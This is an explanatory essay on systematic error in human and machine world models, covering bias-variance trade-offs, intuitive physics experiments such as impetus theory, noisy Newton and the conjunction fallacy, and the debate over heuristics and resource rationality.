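# Systematic Error in Human and Machine World Models

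## What is a world model, and when is its error a bias?

A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes. People, animals and machines use world models to predict or plan. Someone reaching for a light switch in a dark bedroom relies on one, as does a robot that computes where its arm will end up before moving it. Every world model is simpler than what it represents, and nearly all are wrong somewhere. Some of their errors vary in direction, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Systematic errors recur in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur, so they do not average out.

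### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the best-known early account of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He described thinking as translating outside events into symbols, working on the symbols, and translating the result back into events. An engineer does this when calculating whether a bridge will bear a train, without building the bridge. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, does much the same when it adds up oscillations of different frequencies to track the height of the water at a given place. Craik considered the machine a model, though it looks nothing like the sea, because it shares a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it works in the same way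 in the respects that matter at the moment.

He also saw that a model has to fail somewhere. A model is cheaper or quicker than the process it imitates only because the two differ, so at some point it will either show properties the process lacks or lack properties the process has.

Psychologists now call a person's world model of a particular thing or situation a mental model. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), Craik thought that reasoning ran on verbal rules, and the later theory of mental models began independently, more than 25 years after him, as an account of how people understand discourse. In that theory, listeners build a model whose structure matches the described situation as far as possible, and they draw conclusions from it. Similar views developed in other fields. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) traces one line to Edward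 Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats in mazes behave as if they had a map and not merely a chain of habits, and another to control engineers, who found that a good regulator of a system needs a model of that system.

In artificial intelligence, the phrase at first meant something more static. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its "world model" was a set of logical sentences about one state of affairs, such as the locations of the robot and a box. Separate "operators", written by hand, turned one world model into the next. By 1990 some researchers were training neural networks to learn these transitions. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) described a system that built a model by interacting with an unknown environment and improved plans by running them through a chain of such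 models. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related design the same year.

The term "world model" owes much of its current popularity to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). Their agent for a car-racing game had one network that compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, another that predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action, and a small controller of 867 parameters that steered. The two networks learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without access to the score. With only the compressed frames, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled on the corners. When it also received the predictor's internal state, it averaged 906, just over the 900 that counted as solving the game. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned model and then moved it to the real game. They reasoned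 that this should work if the model is "sufficiently accurate for its purpose".

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

### Crossing a room

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning to act from reward, has terms for describing where in a model an error lies. Suppose a person wants to get from bed to the door at night.

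The *state*, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the person stands, where the rug lies and whether the door is open. An *action*, a, is something the person can do, such as take a step forward. The *transition model*, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and the action. Suppose each step moves the person forward, whether or not they fall, and the probability of a fall is 0.02 on bare floor and 0.2 on the loose rug. The *reward*, r(s, a), is a number for how good or bad things are, say −1 for each step, −5 for each fall and 10 for reaching the door. A *policy*, π, is the rule for choosing actions. Barto defines it in *Reinforcement Learning* as assigning a probability to each possible action in each state, with the learner adjusting it to collect as much reward as it can over time.

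Now suppose the direct route takes three steps across the rug and the detour takes five steps on bare floor. The average penalty is 3 × (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 6 points for the direct route and 5 × (1 + 0.02 × 5) = 5.5 points for the detour, so the detour is slightly better. A person who believes the rug is as safe as the floor calculates a penalty of 3.3 points for the direct route and takes it every night. The arithmetic is correct, but the person's transition model uses 0.02 for the rug instead of 0.2, so it is wrong in the same direction each time.

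Behaviour alone does not show that the transition model is wrong. The person might have a correct transition model but a mistaken idea of the state, having forgotten where the rug is. Nobody observes the full state in the dark, which is why Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions. The person might also not much mind falling, in which case the reward differs and there is no error. Separating the transition model from the reward is also useful in practice. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that once an agent has learned how an environment responds to actions, it can use that knowledge for new goals. The person can use the same model to reach the door or the window, and any mistake about the rug will affect both.

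### Explicit and implicit models

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has an explicit world model, meaning one that its designers built in and trained to predict what follows from an action. An implicit world model is one that researchers attribute to a network trained only to predict sequences, such as a language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text. This attribution is plausible because, as Zhu notes, text is full of events, actions and their consequences, and a network that gets better at predicting such descriptions may learn something about what they describe.

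Usage of "explicit" and "implicit" varies. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reserves "explicit" for simulators that people write by hand and calls learned networks "implicit", which would move Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor from explicit to implicit. For studying error, it seems more useful to distinguish models trained to predict consequences (explicit) from those merely attributed to a system (implicit). Researchers can compare an explicit model's predictions with what happens, but they must first show that an implicit model exists.

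Accurate output does not show that a system has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game. They define a world model by what can be computed from a network's internal activity. For example, a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the robot's place on a floor plan from that activity. To exclude trivial cases, they count the model as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same thing directly from the camera image. This definition covers states but not the effects of actions, so it is weaker than what a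 planner needs. It also differs from the engineers' usage, and Li and colleagues note that the networks of Ha and Schmidhuber do not necessarily contain a world model in this sense.

### Omission, random error and systematic error

Omitting a detail is different from getting it wrong. A floor plan without colours contains no information about the colour of the walls, so it can't be wrong about it. Leaving detail out is often a sensible use of limited resources.

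Random error varies from one measurement to the next. A person who paces out the same room ten times will get slightly different lengths, and their average will usually be closer to the truth than a single attempt. But a tape measure that has stretched by two per cent reads short every time, so even the average of ten thousand readings will be too short.

The phrase "under the same conditions" matters in the definition of systematic error because errors made under different conditions can cancel out. Someone who overestimates short distances and underestimates long ones may have an average error of zero over a day. The errors are still systematic, because anyone who knows the distance can predict whether the person will overestimate or underestimate it.

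An omission from a model becomes a systematic error when the missing information would regularly change the answer. For example, each operator in the STRIPS program listed only the facts that an action would change. The program carried over every other fact unaltered, which saved a great deal of computation. Suppose the operator for pushing a box has no entry for objects on top of the box. Then each time the robot pushes a box with a cup on it, the model leaves the cup where the box used to be, and repeating the action does not correct the error.

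### What "bias" means

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average estimate and the true value. The stretched tape is biased in this sense.

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of human judgment from some stated standard, such as truth, logic or probability theory. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe an example with logic as the standard. Participants read that either Jane was kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark was at the window and looking out at the garden. They then read that Jane was kneeling by the fire. Most people concluded that she must be watching television. This does not follow, because the first sentence could be true because of Mark alone, in which case the claim that Jane was both kneeling and watching television would be false even though she was kneeling. Johnson-Laird and Ragni propose that people's quick mental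 models represent what is true in each possibility and omit what is false. If they are right, this systematic error also comes from an omission, though there is a rival account of the same inference.

An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Nothing can learn without one. Suppose a learner has to predict whether a piece of furniture will slide when pushed, and knows only whether each piece is heavy, whether it has wheels and whether it stands on carpet. These three yes-or-no facts give 8 kinds of furniture and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds slide. After the learner observes six of the kinds, without any noise, four rules still fit. For each of the two unseen kinds, two of those rules predict that the piece will slide and two predict that it will stay put. A learner with no preference among the rules therefore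 has no basis for predicting what either unseen kind will do.

A learner that favours rules with a single condition, such as "things on wheels slide", can break the tie. It will be right about furniture it has never seen if such rules hold in its world, but will repeatedly err on the same kinds of furniture if they don't. Whether an inductive bias is good or bad therefore depends on the world in which the learner has to work. The problem is worse when none of the rules the learner can consider is true, in which case statisticians call its model misspecified.

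Outside these technical uses, "bias" means unfair treatment of a social group. This may arise from any of the above, or from accurately learning about an unfair world.

### When the biased predictor is better

Statisticians can say exactly how much bias and scatter each contribute to error. Let the quantity to be predicted be y = f + ε, where f is the true value and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f̂ be the prediction. It varies, because a learner would have learned something slightly different from a different sample of data. Writing E for the average over samples and noise:

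E[(y − f̂)²] = (E[f̂] − f)² + E[(f̂ − E[f̂])²] + σ²

Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance plus noise. This follows from writing the error y − f̂ as (f − E[f̂]) + (E[f̂] − f̂) + ε and squaring the sum. The cross terms average to zero because f − E[f̂] is a constant and the other two parts are independent with mean zero.

If the true value is 10 and there is no noise, a predictor that always gives 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A predictor that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3 has no bias and a variance of 9, so its mean squared error is 9. The biased predictor's error is less than half as large. This is why engineers often accept some bias on purpose, for instance by choosing a simpler model than the data would allow, because doing so may reduce variance by more than it increases squared bias.

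The result holds for single predictions. Averaging three independent predictions from the scattered predictor reduces the variance from 9 to 3, below the other predictor's error of 4, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.09. Averaging a hundred copies of the predictor that gives 12 still leaves an error of 4. Bias can therefore add less error than scatter to a single judgment, but more to the average of many judgments that share it.

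The ranking also depends on squared error being the right measure. Suppose a wall is 10 steps away in the dark. A walker who always estimates 12 steps hits it every night, while one whose estimates scatter evenly around 10 hits it on about half of the nights.

### Wrong by what standard?

We can judge a model by whether it represents the world accurately, whether its parts agree with one another, and whether it serves the task at hand. Craik uses all three criteria in his chapter. He describes predictions that come true, treats inconsistency as a clash between patterns in the brain, and says that models are worth having because they are cheap and convenient.

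A tester can check whether a model is consistent without knowing the truth. If someone judges the window nearer than the door, the door nearer than the wardrobe and the wardrobe nearer than the window, at least one judgment must be wrong, whatever the room's measurements. But consistency is a weak standard, because a model can be perfectly consistent and false throughout.

A world model can be realistic but unreliable for a task, or inaccurate but useful. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory warns that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic scenes and still be unreliable for controlling a robot if it loses track of hidden objects or gets the effects of actions wrong. An inaccurate watch, however, can still be useful. *Understanding Is a Process* describes a watch as a model of the earth's rotation. If the watch is set ten minutes fast, it always shows the wrong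 time, but its error is constant, so it can still time a boiled egg accurately. An owner who leaves home by it each morning reaches the platform ten minutes early and catches the train. A watch set ten minutes slow is equally inaccurate, but its owner misses the train every day.

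## What do people get wrong about the physical world, and why?

Everyday physics is useful for studying systematic error in people's world models. Physicists know what a thrown ball or a toppling stack of plates will do, so an experimenter can tell whether an answer is wrong and in which direction. Psychologists call people's untaught understanding of how objects move and interact *intuitive physics*. They agree about many of the errors but disagree about what causes them. A wrong answer may come from a wrong transition model, such as the belief that a loose rug is as safe as bare floor. It may also come from a wrong estimate of the state, from ignoring part of the scene, or from a rule of thumb that involves no transition model.

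### Curved tubes and impetus

In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* (1980), McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. In a typical problem, a ball rolls out of a spiral tube that lies flat. Nothing pushes the ball sideways after it leaves the tube, so it travels in a straight line. Over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, showed serious misconceptions about motion. Many of them believed that objects would keep moving in curves with no force to bend their path.

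The best-known explanation is that people hold an outdated theory of motion. *Intuitive Physics*, an encyclopedia article (Ullman, 2026), describes this theory as pre-Newtonian and based on *impetus*, a sort of internal push that a moving object picks up and gradually loses. Under this theory, a ball rolling through a spiral tube would pick up a curved impetus and keep curving after it left the tube, until the impetus ran out. If this explanation is right, people see the tube correctly but apply the wrong law of motion. The idea strongly influenced physics teaching, which still aims to find and replace such beliefs.

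Some evidence about children fits this explanation. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the curved-tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-age children made more errors. If people went wrong only for lack of experience, the youngest should have done worst. The result makes more sense if school-age children have learned something that they apply too widely, though it doesn't show that this is an impetus theory.

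Other errors fit the idea of impetus less well. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, found that up to half of their participants believed a ball keeps accelerating after it leaves the thrower's hand, whereas a ball losing its impetus should slow down. *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion* reports that people represent heavy objects as falling much faster than light ones, and attributes this to a rule of thumb linking weight with speed. These errors look more like separate beliefs than consequences of a single theory.

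### The same ball, caught and drawn

A person who relies on a wrong law of motion should make the same mistake in every task that involves that law. *Consistent physics underlying ballistic motion prediction* (2013), a conference paper by Smith, Battaglia and Vul, tested this with three tasks that depend on the same physics and found different errors in each. They published a fuller version as *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* (2018).

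The fuller study analysed 32 students' answers about a ball that swings on a cord and flies off when the cord is cut partway through a swing. In one task, the students watched the pendulum on a screen and moved a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In another, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's flight in both tasks, which limited what they could learn from watching. Finally, they drew the ball's path on paper diagrams of the pendulum at four points in its swing.

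The students were good at the first two tasks. A model that combined the correct laws of motion with some uncertainty closely matched their average responses, with correlations of 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for cutting. The students still made systematic errors, such as putting the bucket too near the middle of the screen, but the model made much the same ones. The students' drawings were far worse. Only 7 of the 32 drew paths that were roughly right, and only 2 got all four right.

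None of the 32 students drew the paths that impetus theory predicts, and Smith and colleagues note that only 11 per cent of people did so in an earlier pendulum study. The students did not share another wrong theory either, as no single pattern accounted for more than 22 per cent of them. Each student's errors correlated with those of the other students at 0.76 on average in the catching task, but at only 0.29 in the drawing task. Impetus theory may still better describe people's answers to the curved-tube problem, which Smith and colleagues did not test.

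Ullman cites the 2013 paper for the claim that the classic errors largely disappear when people see and judge realistic, moving scenes. The second experiment of the 2018 study complicates this claim. Smith and colleagues asked 67 more students to draw the ball's path, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Those who had watched it drew no more correct curves than the others. At the end of a swing, where the ball is motionless for an instant and then drops straight down, only 6 per cent of them were right, compared with 24 per cent of the students who saw only a still picture. Watching the motion seems to have convinced many of them that the ball was still travelling sideways.

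A moving display does not remove the errors by itself, and the kind of answer people have to give also matters. Earlier experiments did find an improvement when people chose between complete animations of the ball's flight. Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose a way of thinking to suit the precision they need. Catching a ball requires an exact position, whereas for a sketch it may be enough to reason that the ball is moving right and gravity will pull it down. They think it less likely that drawings are just a noisier output of the same accurate physics, because people give wrong verbal descriptions of motion even when they haven't drawn anything.

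### Correct laws, uncertain inputs

The model that fitted the catching task is one of several in which people's laws of motion are roughly correct but their information is poor. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, call their version "noisy Newton". In a related account from the same year, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum compared the mind to a video game's physics engine, the software that works out how objects move.

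Suppose someone has to judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. They can see only roughly where each block sits, so many slightly different arrangements fit what they see. They pick one, perhaps with the top block a little further left than it looks, and apply the laws of motion step by step to find out whether the tower stands. Each such run is a *rollout*, a sequence of states, each predicted from the one before. They then repeat this a few times from other possible arrangements. If the tower falls in four runs out of five, they judge that it is about 80 per cent likely to fall.

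This procedure can produce systematic error even though it uses no false physical laws. If a tower is barely stable, some arrangements that look the same to the observer would fall, so the observer will give the tower some chance of falling every time, although it never does.

Collisions are a less obvious case. When object A slides into a stationary object B, people asked which is heavier tend to choose A, even when B is somewhat heavier. Psychologists call this the *motor object bias*. Many took it as strong evidence that people use rules of thumb, such as "the object that moves faster after the collision is lighter", instead of Newtonian mechanics.

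Sanborn and colleagues showed how the bias could arise without such rules. Let u be the velocity of an object before the collision and v its velocity afterwards, with motion to the right as positive. Conservation of momentum gives the ratio of the masses:

m_A / m_B = (v_B − u_B) / (u_A − v_A)

The masses are therefore equal when the sum of the velocities is the same before and after the collision (u_A + u_B = v_A + v_B), and A is heavier when the sum is larger afterward. Someone who could see all four velocities exactly would always judge the masses correctly.

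But people see velocities imprecisely, and they also have expectations. Sanborn and colleagues assume that people expect slow speeds more than fast ones. The best estimate of an uncertain speed then lies somewhere between what the person saw and what they expected, so people underestimate high speeds. This wouldn't matter if they underestimated the two sums equally. However, Newton's laws also imply that

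v_A + v_B = (u_A + u_B) + (1 + e) × (m_A − m_B)/(m_A + m_B) × (u_A − u_B)

where e measures how bouncy the collision is, from 0 for objects that stick together to 1 for a perfect bounce. The last term averages zero over all the collisions a person might see, but it varies from one to another. The sum after the collision is therefore more variable than the sum before, and people's expectations about it are looser and pull their estimate down less. If the masses and bounciness vary as Sanborn and colleagues assume, its variance is 16/9 as large.

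Suppose A hits B, which is at rest and has the same mass. A arrives at 10 cm per second and stops, and B leaves at 10. The person expects the sum of the speeds to have a variance of 36 before the collision and 64 after it, and their perception adds noise with a variance of 36 to each sum, a large amount chosen to make the effect easy to see. If they happen to register the true speeds, their best estimate of each sum is the observed value times the expected variance, divided by the expected variance plus the noise variance. That is 10 × 36/72 = 5 before the collision and 10 × 64/100 = 6.4 after it. Because the sum seems to have grown, A seems heavier than B.

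If B leaves at 8 instead of 10, B is actually 25 per cent heavier than A. The estimates are now 5 and 5.12, so A still seems slightly heavier. The full model estimates all the quantities together, not one sum at a time, but it is biased in the same direction.

Sanborn and colleagues also measured the bias by finding the mass ratio at which people were equally likely to choose either object. Without bias, this ratio would be 1. For perfectly bouncy collisions it was 0.91, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. When e was 0.5, the ratio was 0.59, so A seemed as heavy as B when its mass was only 59 per cent of B's. The noisy Newton model fitted the answers better than a model built from two rules of thumb.

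Perhaps more impressively, the noisy Newton model explains why an earlier experiment found a stronger bias when people couldn't see the objects approach. In the model, people who can't see the initial speeds have to rely more on their expectation that things move slowly. If people simply chose the object that moved faster at first, hiding that part of the motion should have removed the bias. Sanborn and colleagues chose the amount of noise and the width of the expectations to match human answers, but when they varied these and other settings one at a time, the average bias remained in 94 per cent of the variations.

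### Two events judged likelier than one

In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) accept that perceptual noise can explain a few errors, including the one about colliding objects, but argue that it can't explain most. For example, people make basic errors about balance beams, although a balance beam obeys the same laws as a tower of blocks, and adding noise to the positions of the parts does not reproduce those errors. They also retell the story of the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced diver who sank after slipping off a boat while carrying three people's lead weight belts. Lawson knew the belts were heavy but didn't take that into account.

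*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, 2020) presented a more direct challenge. Participants watched animations in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. The animation stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. Participants judged how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. Separately, after watching the same clip or its mirror image, they judged how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

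The second outcome can't be likelier than the first, because the sphere ends up on the grass in both. Yet the 60 participants gave the second an average probability of 44.7 per cent and the first only 37.4 per cent. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. It was already known from verbal problems, most famously one about a woman named Linda. After reading a description of her politics, most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

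The physical version is a problem for the noisy simulation account because noise can't explain it. If the sphere ends up on the grass in four of ten simulations, then the cannonball can hit the sphere and the sphere end up on the grass in at most four. This is true even if the simulated physics is badly wrong. Someone who runs new simulations for each question might occasionally rank the two probabilities wrongly by chance, but this wouldn't happen consistently across people and scenes.

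Ludwin-Peery and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 180 new participants, to check whether people were misreading the question. They tried three wordings, one of which asked how likely it was that "both will happen". The average gap was 7.2 percentage points and did not differ detectably between wordings. A third experiment tested 100 people on other scenes. The gap was 10.1 points for two balls flying towards a bucket, 3.7 for a ball that might bounce off a backstop into a tube, and 4.8 for still pictures of towers that contained a block of unknown weight. In follow-up work, people who made large errors on the Linda problem also tended to make large errors about dice, but not about physical scenes, so the physical fallacy may have a separate cause.

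Davis and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote *Broken Physics*, also summarise experiments from 2021 in which people found it hard to keep track of ten objects and often failed to notice when one or two appeared or vanished. In some cases they also failed to keep the different parts of a scene synchronised. A physics engine can't make either mistake, because it stores every object and updates them all together.

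### Leaving the cannonball out

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept the conjunction result but reply that people do simulate, though only the objects that seem relevant to the question. On this account, people asked only whether the sphere will end up on the grass sometimes ignore the cannonball because the question doesn't mention it. They include it when asked about both events.

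Let H mean that the cannonball hits the sphere, G that the sphere ends up on the grass, and s the probability that a person includes the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The model's two judgments are:

p(G) = s × [p(H) p(G | H) + (1 − p(H)) p(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × p(G | no H)

p(H and G) = p(H) p(G | H)

Suppose the sphere starts directly above the hole. It has a 60 per cent chance of being hit by the cannonball, a 90 per cent chance of reaching the grass if hit, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. The probability that it ends up on the grass is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. The probability that it is hit and ends up on the grass is 0.54, which is lower, as it should be. Someone who ignores the cannonball puts the probability of reaching the grass at 0.05. If people include the cannonball 87 per cent of the time, their average judgment is 0.87 × 0.56 + 0.13 × 0.05 ≈ 0.49.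 This is lower than 0.54, so as a group they commit the conjunction fallacy.

If the sphere starts above the grass instead, ignoring the cannonball hardly matters, because the sphere will probably land on the grass anyway. So the model predicts that the fallacy will disappear. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes that varied where the sphere started and how directly the cannonball was heading for it. Across all the scenes, people rated the two events together 5.9 points *less* likely than the grass alone, so there was no fallacy overall. But in the four scenes most like those in *Broken Physics*, they rated the two events together 9 points more likely than the grass alone.

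Bass and colleagues fitted the value of 87 per cent to these data. It was the only number they had to fit, since the participants estimated the other probabilities. With it, the model's predictions of the gap correlated at 0.91 with people's answers across the 15 scenes. The data can't show whether 87 per cent of people always include the cannonball or everyone includes it 87 per cent of the time. People also committed the fallacy in some scenes where the model predicts little or none, so the model can't be the whole explanation.

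It is less clear how well partial simulation explains errors about other scenes. People could easily leave out an unmentioned backstop, but the towers are harder to explain. Whether a tower will stand depends on every block in it, so people would have to leave out a block's possible weight rather than a moving object. Bass and colleagues suggest that a similar omission might explain the older finding that many people expect an object dropped from a plane to fall straight down. These people may simulate the fall but leave out the plane's forward motion. If so, partial simulation would explain one of the errors usually attributed to a false theory of motion.

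Almost any error could be explained by saying that people left something out of their mental simulation, and Bass and colleagues do not try to explain how people decide what is relevant. An independent measure of what people can simulate would help, and there is some evidence of this kind. In 2024, Balaban and Ullman reported that people can follow only one moving object at a time in their imagination, which would explain why they leave out the cannonball.

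### Mixing simulation with rules of thumb

Ullman describes hybrid proposals, including one by Sosa, Gershman and Ullman from 2025, in which the mind has several methods for dealing with physical problems, rather than one, and combines them or chooses between them according to the context. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, for instance, people could run a simulation or use the rule "If it's tall, it'll fall". The rule is quicker and takes less computation, but it applies to fewer cases and fails more often.

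Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, tried to find the point at which people switch between mental simulation and heuristics. They showed students pictures of upright cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 conditions varied the shape of the cup, how full it was, and the shape and size of the marbles. People overestimated the angle by about 8 degrees on average when the correct answer was small and underestimated it by about 10 degrees when it was large. The change from overestimating to underestimating came at about 65 degrees.

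A noisy simulation produced overestimates like those at small angles, but no version of it produced the underestimates at large ones. A simple formula based on the cup and the marbles fitted the large angles better. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore combined the two, assuming that larger tilts take longer to simulate and that people give up on simulations that take too long. The combined model worked best when it switched from simulation to the formula at 68.2 degrees. Its typical error in predicting people's answers was 10 degrees, compared with 17.5 for simulation alone and 12.1 for the formula alone.

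This is weaker evidence for a switch than it may seem, because Li, Ma and colleagues did not measure how long anyone spent simulating, and they fitted and judged the model on the same data. A simpler explanation is also possible. Someone who is unsure of an angle and moves their estimate towards a typical value will overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones without changing methods. The same pull towards expectations produces the motor object bias, and none of the models compared included this pull.

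### Telling the accounts apart

All four accounts allow for systematic error, so finding another error does little to decide between them. They differ in when they expect errors to appear:

| Account | Prediction that sets it apart | Finding that is hard for it |
|---|---|---|
| Impetus theory | People make the same mistake in every task that involves the same motion | Students caught the ball accurately but drew its path wrongly |
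| Noisy simulation | Errors change with uncertainty, but judgments of probability stay consistent | People rated two events together as likelier than one of them |
| Partial simulation | Mentioning an object changes the answer, but only where that object would affect the outcome | The fallacy also appeared in scenes where the model predicts little or none |
| Simulation mixed with rules of thumb | The pattern of errors changes when a problem becomes too costly to simulate | The switch in the marble task may be a gradual pull towards typical angles |

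Some of these accounts can be true together. A person might run a noisy simulation of part of a scene and use a remembered rule for the rest. The evidence seems strongest against the two extreme positions, that people always apply one false theory and that they always run a complete and accurate simulation. It is less decisive about the positions in between.

As of July 2026, Ullman sees no strong consensus. The main dispute is about the form of the mental computation, and in particular whether people simulate at all. Some researchers think people could rely on logical rules or large combinations of visual features instead. Researchers also disagree about how far basic principles, such as that solid objects do not pass through one another, are innate rather than learned. Ullman helped develop both partial simulation and one of the hybrid accounts, so he is not a neutral observer, but the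 article includes the critics' objections.

The hybrid accounts also face a problem that Davis and colleagues raised about noisy simulation. Unless a theory specifies in advance which problems people will simulate, it can explain a good answer as simulation and a bad one as a rule of thumb. Smith and colleagues suggest varying how precise a drawing has to be. If people choose their method according to the precision they need, the same students who sketch the wrong path for the pendulum ball should draw a better one when the task requires more precision.

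## Is a simplified model a mistake or a good use of limited thought?

Someone who leaves the cannonball out of a mental simulation saves some effort but gets some answers systematically wrong. Psychologists and economists have argued for fifty years about what such errors show. They mostly agree about what people do, but disagree about what people ought to do instead and whether effort, scarce data or the consequences of different mistakes can excuse a wrong answer.

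### Heuristics and biases

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that are quick and often good enough but lead to systematic errors. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting number *anchoring*.

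The anchoring experiment is hard to defend as a good use of limited thought, because a number from a wheel of fortune holds no information about Africa. The conjunction fallacy is hard to defend for a similar reason: two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, whatever a person's goals are. Tversky and Kahneman also reported that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, which suggests that the participants were not simply being lazy.

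The programme has been better at finding biases than at predicting new ones. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to tell in advance which one a person will use.

### Predicting better by ignoring information

Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that simple rules can predict better than complicated ones, as well as saving effort. One such rule is "take the best". To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks the available clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that differs between the cities. If that clue is having a team in the top football league, the person picks the city with a team and ignores the remaining clues.

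The argument depends on the trade-off between bias and variance. Someone who weighs every clue has to learn the weights from experience, and with little experience the weights will partly reflect chance. A simple rule is more biased but varies less from sample to sample.

Suppose someone predicts journey times from a weighted sum of several clues, and the unpredictable part of the time has a variance of 100. If they fit the weights by ordinary least squares, the standard method, each extra weight learned from n journeys adds about 100/n to the mean squared error. With 20 journeys, a weight for the weather adds about 5, so if ignoring the weather would add only 3, it is better to ignore it. With 200 journeys, the weight adds only about 0.5, so the weather is worth including.

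This calculation doesn't depend on thinking being hard. A computer that used the same method would also do better to ignore the weather after 20 journeys. But an ideal statistician would give the weather a small weight instead of ignoring it, so the result shows only that ignoring a clue can be better than using it carelessly.

This defence, known as *ecological rationality*, covers only errors that come from rules suited to a person's usual surroundings. It can't make the conjunction fallacy correct. It may justify anchoring better, because in ordinary conversation a number mentioned just before a question is often relevant. Lieder and Griffiths describe several biases that researchers have explained this way, by showing how the laboratory task differs from the environment people's strategies are adapted to.

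### When one mistake costs more than another

According to *error management theory*, which Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle defended in 2006, a biased judgment can be better than an unbiased one if mistakes in one direction do more harm. For example, a forager who finds a mushroom that may be poisonous can do better by overestimating the risk, because eating a poisonous mushroom is worse than leaving a safe one.

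Let p be the probability that the mushroom is poisonous. Suppose that eating a poisonous one costs 1,000 points and throwing away an edible one costs 1. The forager should throw the mushroom away when

1,000 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A forager who follows this rule will treat a great many edible mushrooms as poisonous. Nearly all of the mistakes will be in the same direction, yet the forager will lose fewer points than someone who throws away only the mushrooms that are probably poisonous.

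However, unequal costs of error are a better defence of biased decisions than of biased world models. A forager who correctly puts the risk that a mushroom is poisonous at 1 per cent will throw it away, and so will one who wrongly puts the risk at 50 per cent. But the second forager will make worse decisions about other things, such as how much to pay for an expert's opinion. The false belief helps only if the forager wouldn't otherwise act cautiously, perhaps because there is no time to weigh the costs.

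### Paying for thought

The defence with the widest reach is *resource rationality*, the view that minds make the best use of limited time, memory and computation. Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic for a given situation as the one that maximises the expected value of the result minus the expected cost of reaching it:

h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)] }

Here H is the set of heuristics a person's brain can carry out, u is the value of the resulting judgment or decision, and the cost depends on how long the heuristic takes and what else the person could have done with the same mental resources. People do not have to solve this equation, which would take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, development and learning have already found good solutions to most of the problems people face.

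Their explanation of anchoring shows how the trade-off can produce a bias. On this account, people start from a first guess and adjust it repeatedly until another adjustment is no longer worth the time. In a simplified example, a person's first guess is 32 units away from the answer that unlimited thought would give, and each adjustment halves the distance. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 3 points for each adjustment. The first three adjustments reduce the loss from error by 16, 8 and 4 points. A fourth would reduce it by only 2, so the person stops 4 units short of the answer, always on the side of the first guess.

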